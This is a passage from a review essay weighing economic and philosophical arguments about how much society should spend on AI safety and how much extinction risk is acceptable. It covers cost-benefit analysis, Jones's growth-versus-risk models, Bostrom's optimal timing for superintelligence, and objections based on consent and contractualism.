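Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures rather than a share of GDP. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

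Their package includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with at most about $10 billion of that going to AI. They also expect it to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

They then choose assumptions that count against their own case. They value each life at only $7 million, place all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits at 7 per cent a year. The benefits still come to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs if they instead use the Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life, a 3 per cent discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-point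 cut in risk.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they do not want governments to base policy on it, because it can justify almost any sacrifice today. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would not keep it in office. Cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use, would require much less sacrifice, they argue, because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety.

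They also believe that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. Many of the measures that most reduce existential risk also save present lives cheaply, so an ordinary budget would pay for them. Once those measures are in place, further ones reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it destroys civilisation if it does. The combined risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the chance of spread would cut that risk by half a percentage point on its own, but by only a quarter of a point if an early-warning system had already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen destroys civilisation.

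Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild, would do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. They want longtermists to commit to this compromise even when lobbying in private, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens' preferences and partly because the public may shut longtermists out if it expects them to go too far.

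The political argument is strong against policies that nobody would vote for, but cost-benefit analysis can also lead to such policies. Even with no weight on future generations, Jones's baseline budget would take, every year for a decade, about four times the share of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid-19. Citizens might want to spend this much if they accepted his inputs, but most have never considered them. The claim that longtermists would lose little is more a judgement than a finding, and Shulman and Thornley illustrate it with a graph that they say is not to scale.

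### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's spending model assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. His earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), examines when it would be better not to use it. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1 per cent to show how the trade-off works.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. An extra year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American. Jones shows that society should run the AI until this multiple reaches 10, which here is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, and then switch it off.

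How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple then reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 per cent chance of extinction along the way. When gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. When gamma is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a 2 per cent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the target falls to 5. The multiple is already above that, so society should not switch the AI on at all.

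In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once, and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

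Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when gamma is 2 or more, because well-being then has a ceiling. If death scores zero and a year of average American life today scores 6, no amount of wealth can raise a year above 7 when gamma is 2. Risking death to go from 6 to 7 makes sense only if the chance of dying is below one in seven. Ordinary growth would bring half the gain anyway, so the highest acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent.

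Extra years of life do not lose value in this way. Halving the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A person who wants to stay alive cares about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medical advances than on greater wealth, unless gamma is close to 1.

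People also differ in what they stand to gain. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones points out that an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poorer countries may accept more risk. AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. He says his results are not prescriptive.

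The first version of the model gives AI an unfair advantage, because consumption stops growing when the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent and finds that society should run the AI for less time, in one case 15 years instead of 37.

### From guesses to budgets

Jones's budget depends on his estimate of the risk, and serious estimates differ widely. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With a risk of 5 per cent and his other baseline values, his equation gives a budget of about a third of GDP. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses probabilities of catastrophe of 25 and 75 per cent, taking the lower one from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100. Jones's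 equation gives a budget of nearly half of GDP if the risk is 25 per cent, and zero if it is 0.2 per cent.

The effect of spending is even less certain. On Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion removes about a thousandth of 1 per cent of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill, in their case for longtermism, assumed that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of it, a thousand times as much. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package cuts total risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, while the same sum in Jones's model cuts AI risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. None of these figures is based on measured results. If Greaves and MacAskill are right, a few hundred billion dollars would remove nearly all the risk that money can remove, and 15.8 per cent of GDP would be far too much.

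It is also hard to see what the larger sums would buy. Jones's baseline budget is more than $4 trillion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley think AI safety and governance might need at most $10 billion over a decade. Budgets like Jones's make more sense as income given up than as research grants. Most of the cost of responding to Covid-19 was lost output, and Jones's possible ways to reduce AI risk include slowing development and focusing on narrower systems, such as tools for medical research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) adds that AI companies do not bear the full risk they create for everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety.

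Even a well-chosen programme might not find anyone willing to pay for it. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's budget with US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion reduced the chance of an impact wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. That saves an expected 4,000 or so American lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones places on a life.

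Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may struggle to judge tiny probabilities. The public doesn't seem indifferent, since 60 per cent of Americans in a survey she cites wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority. Countries can also leave the work to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. She expects this problem to be worse for AI. If one country holds back its AI development, others can profit by pressing ahead, which could undo the gain in safety.

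The value of a life is uncertain for risks this large. Economists infer it from the choices people make about risks of around one in 10,000, and Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one. His model partly allows for this, because each further dollar people give up hurts them more. But it leaves out any loss that occurs only if everybody dies. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though he accepts that many people see a difference. Anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction should want a larger budget than Jones's.

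### The values inside the method

Cost-benefit analysis takes its prices from people's own choices, but it still depends on a value judgement about whose choices and whose lives to count. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, but their main calculation counts only the 181,500 American lives, less than 4 per cent of the total. They believe that foreign lives matter morally and give governments a further reason to act. If those lives are valued at what people would pay for safety, however, poorer people's lives count for less because they can pay less. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a life in Europe are about half the US figure, in line with lower incomes. An agency could use one value for everyone, but that would put equality ahead of willingness to pay.

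The result also depends on the discount rate. At 7 per cent a year, a life saved ten years from now counts about half as much as a life saved today, and at 2 per cent it counts more than four-fifths as much. US agencies have used both rates. One reason for discounting is that money invested today will grow. Another is pure time preference, which longtermists reject.

*The A.I. Dilemma* relies on an implicit view about population. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each moment and keeps the birth rate fixed, so when AI halves the death rate, the population grows faster and the total rises. In *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, the highest acceptable risk of extinction ranges from 8 to 52 per cent, depending on how one values a larger population. The effect is strongest for people who care most about the future. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, weighting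 the future more heavily lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when gamma is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent. A longtermist who accepted that model without examining its assumptions about population would therefore endorse an appalling gamble.

Even the decision to put a number on a benefit is partly a value judgement. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the monetary value of lives saved by rules on ozone and fine particles. The agency said its earlier valuations were too uncertain. A spokesperson quoted by The Republic said this was not the same as "not valuing the human health impact". Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method more than four decades ago, told Carrier Management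 (2026) that using a value of zero was unprecedented. The benefits of AI safety are much less certain than those of clean air. An agency that left out uncertain benefits but still counted the costs would spend nothing on AI safety, however likely it thought a catastrophe was.

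## Would people alive today be better off with faster development?

Jones found that longer lives could justify much larger risks from AI than greater wealth could. Bostrom (2026) has since developed the argument from longer lives in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers what would be best for people already alive. He finds that they would often do better, on average, to accept a substantial risk of extinction than to wait decades for safer AI. His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" concluded that a total utilitarian should accept millions of years of delay for slightly better odds of survival.

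The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Bostrom uses both terms loosely because his argument doesn't depend on the exact boundary between them. Catastrophe is the only AI risk in his models, so they apply to AI safety in the narrow sense.

### A patient who will die anyway

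Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, whereas opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Without surgery, a patient with severe heart disease will probably die within months, although the risk on any one day is small. The patient might die during the operation, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could reasonably accept a high risk, or wait a while if a more skilful surgeon were on the way.

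About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His first model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. A launch kills everyone immediately with probability x and otherwise succeeds. If people can expect to live another L₀ years without superintelligence and L₁ years with it, launching raises life expectancy when

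(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, which means x < 1 − L₀ ÷ L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the age of a typical person. For L₁, he supposes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97 per cent.

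If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

The rule is based on average life expectancy, so a risk can be acceptable under it even when everyone would almost certainly die on the first day. At a risk of 97 per cent, life expectancy is 3 per cent of 1,400 years, or 42 years, which is slightly better than 40.

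### How long to wait for safer AI

A patient can postpone surgery, and developers can postpone a launch while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's second model the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile 2.5 per cent of people die each year, the rate that matches a life expectancy of 40 years. The best time to launch comes when another month of waiting would cost as many expected years of life as it saved. From his formulas, that happens when the risk has fallen to

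(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the speed at which safety work lowers the risk. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the result is 19 per cent. If the risk is already lower than that, people gain on average from an immediate launch. If it starts at 50 per cent, they should wait 9.4 years for it to come down. Their life expectancy is then about 910 years, compared with 700 if developers launch at once.

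The next table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | Wait 31 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 4.8 years |

In the model, the longest waits are best when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly. If safety work is fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. If it is very slow, waiting usually saves fewer people than die in the meantime, so launching at once is best even when the chance of killing everyone is 50 per cent. If the risk is extreme and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

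### What extra years are worth

So far every year of life has had the same value. Bostrom changes this in three steps.

He begins with pure time preference, meaning that people value their own later years less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore shrinks the possible gain much more than the years people would be risking, so they should wait longer. It affects the now-or-never rule even more, cutting the highest acceptable risk from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

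Next he assumes that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer, which favours an earlier launch up to a point. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait about three and a half years even for an infinitely good life, because waiting improves their chance of getting it. A large gain in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the better life to start soon.

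Finally, he allows each extra year of life to add less value than the one before. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends at once. This diminishing value makes people more cautious and moves the launch later again.

The table follows the case of a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

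| Change to the model | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improves over time | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount later years at 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year adds less value | 8.4 years | 21% |

None of these changes lengthens the wait to decades, but the last one assumes only mild risk aversion. Bostrom takes his main setting for it from health economics studies. A person with those preferences would refuse the coin toss but would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Many people would probably refuse that too, and their best date would be later.

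### Hurry first, then pause

Developers cannot yet launch superintelligence, and safety research may not advance at a steady pace. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until AGI is ready, and the second is a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety work to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it in their work, and to slow down later as the easier problems run out.

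In his examples, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first weeks or months of the pause, then by 25 per cent a year for about a year, by 5 or 10 per cent a year for several years, and finally by 2 per cent a year. On the simple life-years formula, a pause is worth continuing at the 70 per cent rate while the risk exceeds 2 per cent. The risk must exceed 8 per cent at the 25 per cent rate, and 32 per cent at the 5 per cent rate.

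Suppose AGI arrives with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Three months of very fast safety progress reduce this to 15 per cent, and another year of fast progress reduces it to 11 per cent. If progress then slows to 5 per cent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch after a 15-month pause, with the risk of extinction still at 11 per cent.

If decision-makers can also change the length of the first phase, they should often shorten it, because the same amount of time improves safety more once AGI exists. In one case, AGI would have arrived in five years, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on his expectation that safety research will go fastest at the end. If researchers can already learn most of what they need from early systems, hurrying through the first phase sacrifices safety for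 a smaller benefit.

The best length for a pause also depends on how likely people are to die while they wait. If systems just short of AGI help people to make biological weapons or start wars, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. A drug that slowed ageing would make waiting safer and allow a longer pause. If it cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, people would face a smaller risk of death over 50 years of waiting than they now face over 10.

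In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk at the start of the pause could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, all equally likely. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64.

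Testing can therefore make the launch earlier or later. If a system passes several tests, developers should launch it, usually within a year or two, but if it keeps failing, they should keep working. Bostrom points out that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date varies from person to person. If the risk is again 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then by Bostrom's formula an 80-year-old with eight years to live does best if developers launch immediately. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so, counting only life-years, they lose nothing by waiting while the risk falls. Poverty and illness make people more willing to risk an early launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

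Prioritarians give extra weight to the worst off. If these are the old, the sick and the poor, that weight favours an earlier launch than equal weighting would. Bostrom reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Whether old people count as badly off depends on what we measure. They have fewer years left than the young, which strengthens their claim to priority, but they have already enjoyed more years, which weakens it. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the medicine merely from having lived for less time.

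He prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, that comparison still favours speed, because today's young people can expect to live longer in total than most of today's old people, thanks to decades of medical progress. In poor countries, where many infants die, he finds the result unclear.

A different view, which he calls the "full cup", would reverse the argument. On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but years beyond that add little. An 80-year-old has already had a full life, while a child has most of a normal life to lose. The young, who benefit from waiting, would therefore have the strongest claims, and the best launch date would be considerably later.

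Bostrom thinks people who hold the full-cup view confuse age with the pain, loneliness and frailty that often come with it. If medicine restored youthful health, he sees no reason why a year at 75 should be worth less than a year at 35. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about how a society should weigh their eighties against a child's chance to grow up.

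The prioritarian argument has another weakness. Bostrom identifies the worst off by how people would fare if nobody built AGI. A prioritarian could instead look at how people's lives actually turn out, and a child who died at five in a failed AGI launch would have had a worse life than almost anyone who dies of old age. This version of prioritarianism gives great weight to avoiding such a catastrophe.

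### What Bostrom sets aside

Bostrom leaves out future generations and defers analysis from the impersonal view to later work. He also excludes what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens or the moral status of digital minds, although he believes they matter. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

One reason for this caution is that nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and attempts to change it have other effects. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits. These are among the most serious:

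- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people refuse another when it would help.
- Development moves underground or to less careful countries, or into military projects that a ban exempts.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so capabilities jump dangerously when it ends.
- Governments build a system of control to enforce the pause and later use it for repression.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever receives the benefits.

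In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues against pausing now on the basis of the last of these fears. The post claims that recent progress depends heavily on growing investment, that a pause would destroy the momentum, and that restarting would be difficult.

Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are. They also don't apply equally to every kind of pause. He looks most favourably on a leading company using some of its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. Such a pause can't last long, because leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the risks he lists. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, though he thinks it the most likely to become permanent.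 He also says that calls for a pause might do good even if they fail, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

### Children, strangers and the survival of humanity

People care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. Bostrom considers love for others, but he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers.

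His critics answer that this counts only how long existing people live. Many parents also want their children to have families, and many people would hate for humanity to end, even after their own deaths. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has reason to respect these wishes, because people alive today hold them. The wishes all count against extinction, and they still count when an earlier launch could help a dying relative.

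In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said that the wish for humanity to survive needed a separate analysis, which he might never write. He doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but he thinks it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", a metaphor for handling moral uncertainty by giving weight to several moral views. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than everyone who might ever live. His defenders point out that people have fewer children than they used to and spend most of their money on living relatives.

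This evidence shows that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but not that they give them none. Even a modest weight changes the result. Suppose people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chances. In the simple model with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction at launch would drop from 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

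The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom's earlier work helped make existential risk a serious subject, and Häggström faults him for publishing the case for existing people first and postponing the case for future ones, since a disaster might happen before the second paper appears. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", the tactic of advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that we should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view.

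Bostrom has accepted that people may quote the paper without its conditions. In February, Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the abstract, which states the person-affecting assumption. By November, International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) had put 1,400 years in its headline, though it called the estimate theoretical.

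Häggström also objects that the models are based on people's well-being when they should be based on what people want. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He considers it paternalistic to overrule them because they misunderstand their own interests, and he is appalled that the paper never mentions consent. His 1 per cent figure is only a guess, but Bostrom's own remark about the coin toss suggests that people are more cautious than a simple count of life-years would imply.

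Häggström is less fair when he notes that an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent is sometimes optimal in the model. In the simple model this happens only when safety work makes almost no progress. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the optimal wait is 15 years.

### Killing 97 per cent for the sake of the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One critic noticed that this would include a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people, about 7.8 billion, and give the other 240 million 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, the same as in a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The simple rule permits both, but hardly anyone would accept a launch that was certain to kill billions.

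Bostrom replied that the simple rule only identifies when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. His later models include considerations that the rule ignores. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. A lottery that kills some people and spares others also creates great inequality, which a shared disaster does not.

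The critic replied that the later models also treat killing some people as equivalent to exposing everyone to a risk of death, though at lower percentages. For example, if a 50 per cent risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the second model recommends launching when the risk reaches 32 per cent. Most people would also condemn a plan to kill 32 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries.

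For anyone who cares at all about the future, the shared gamble is in one way worse than the massacre, because the massacre leaves survivors who can rebuild, as does the lesser of Parfit's two wars. Bostrom's point about inequality is a reason to prefer the shared gamble, but it does not make the average a good guide to what is permissible. Someone who rejects the massacre needs a principle about what people may do to one another, and that principle may also limit the gamble.

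The models also treat death as the worst outcome. A failed launch might instead leave people under the control of a cruel ruler or a hostile AI system. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the highest acceptable risk under the simple rule would fall from 97 per cent to 49 per cent.

### How much depends on living for 1,400 years?

Some critics think the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary and decides the result. The next table tests this with Bostrom's two simplest models. The last column again assumes a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

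| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 13.9 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 1 million years | Over 99.99% | 9.1 years |

Raising the assumed life expectancy from 1,400 years to a million hardly changes how long it is best to wait. Whether superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives, and whose, matters more. If only one person in ten received the life-extending treatment and the others gained nothing, average life expectancy would still be 176 years. The simple rule would then allow a 77 per cent risk, although nine people in ten would be taking it for no benefit. The prioritarian case for speed would also disappear if the old, sick and poor were among those who gained nothing.

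There may also be ways to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom says that a medical breakthrough without it could push the best launch date back considerably, but he never estimates how likely one is. Asked about this, he replied that progress against ageing has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason why any pause should come late.

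The models assume that 2.5 per cent of people die each year from the start, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of 8 billion people. The higher rate gives the right life expectancy, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years, when most people are still young or middle-aged, and so exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At a constant 0.8 per cent, the best wait in the table's 1,400-year case would be about 19 years, and developers would launch at a risk of 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between 9 and 19 years.

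## May developers expose everyone to a risk without consent?

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Even a surgeon with good odds needs the patient's consent, and no developer has asked the 8 billion people whom a failed launch could kill. Some people argue for safety on the ground that developers may not impose such a risk on others without their consent, and they would restrict dangerous AI development even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms.

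### A taxi at an opening bridge

Olle Häggström, who criticised Bostrom for never mentioning consent, had already made an argument of this kind. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge begins to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the GPT-5 model.

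Häggström sees three differences between the cases. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, 8 billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people at risk. He thinks each difference obliges Altman to be more careful than the driver. The argument from the number of lives is less clear-cut than he suggests, because AI also offers far more than five minutes. A passenger with a burst appendix might want the driver to jump, but the driver would still have to ask the other two passengers.

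OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without a catastrophe. This doesn't prove the release was justified, any more than a safe landing would justify the jump. Häggström's historical example is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and three of them judged it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as we now do, that ignition was impossible.

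### How much risk is tolerable?

Häggström does not demand zero risk, because even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, and nobody should stay at home for that reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

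A limit like Aaronson's has to cover AI development as a whole. If developers accepted a separate 2 per cent risk of extinction for each release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Keeping the total risk at 2 per cent would mean limiting the risk from each of the 35 to about one in 1,700.

Other industries accept much less risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is strong, but a society that gives up a nuclear plant can usually get its electricity elsewhere, while people disagree about whether there is a safer way to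 get what superintelligence might provide.

People also have no authority to apply their own risk limits to others. Aaronson can accept a 2 per cent risk for himself, but not for a neighbour whose limit is one in a million.

### Asking 8 billion people

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the risks can refuse the treatment. Häggström asks whether this could work for AI and draws on a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead. Without a veto, individuals could not opt out, and Hansson thinks it would then be wrong to speak of informed consent. If even one person in a million objected to a launch, there would be 8,000 vetoes, and infants could neither consent nor object.

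If imposing a risk required everyone's consent, a pause on AI development would be blocked too. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. They acknowledge that this would sacrifice useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule. Some of the world's 8 billion people, including patients hoping for a cure, would certainly refuse to accept that loss or that risk.

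If people can veto both launching superintelligence and pausing it, nothing is permitted, so a consent rule needs a default for when they disagree. Supporters of a pause say the default should be a world without superintelligence, since nobody normally needs permission to leave others as they are. This argument is persuasive when a company holds back its own system, but less so when a government forbids a willing company to treat a willing patient.

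Häggström proposes collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says that at present "we have none of this". An election would make the decision more legitimate, but the outvoted would still bear a risk they had rejected. In addition, the leading companies are American, and a US election would exclude the roughly 96 per cent of people at risk who are not American.

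### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists judge an act by whether we could justify it to each person it affects, not by whether those people have agreed to it. In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people do not add up to a large one.

*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones, a technician, is trapped against live wires in a television transmitter during the World Cup final. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes and annoy millions of viewers. A contractualist would free him, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

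Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the dispute with air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so we can expect about ten of them to be severely injured.

Ex ante contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. They permit air travel because a one-in-a-million risk is a smaller burden than never being able to fly. Ex post contractualists look instead at the complaints of the people who will be hurt. On their view air travel is wrong, because somebody will foreseeably lose an arm, which is worse than missing a holiday. Critics reply that this would rule out much of ordinary life.

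Endörfer finds a fault in the ex ante view too. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm to falling debris. Most people think he should receive compensation for the arm, but the ex ante view can justify compensating him only for the tiny risk he faced beforehand.

Many AI harms resemble falling debris in that each person's risk is tiny, but somebody will foreseeably be hurt. This would be true if a billion people used a model and a few criminals among them used it to attack strangers. The ex ante view allows the release if the benefits to individuals are larger than these small risks. On the ex post view, the victims' complaints count in full, and the developer would need at least to take proper care and compensate them.

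Extinction is different because either everyone dies or nobody does. A 1 per cent risk of extinction leaves a 99 per cent chance of no victims. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable only if it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it, and he allows that ex post contractualists might discount less likely harms. They could then find it easier to justify a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone than an airline industry that injures ten people. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the ex post view needs a separate rule for catastrophes. Compensation also helps to justify air travel, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

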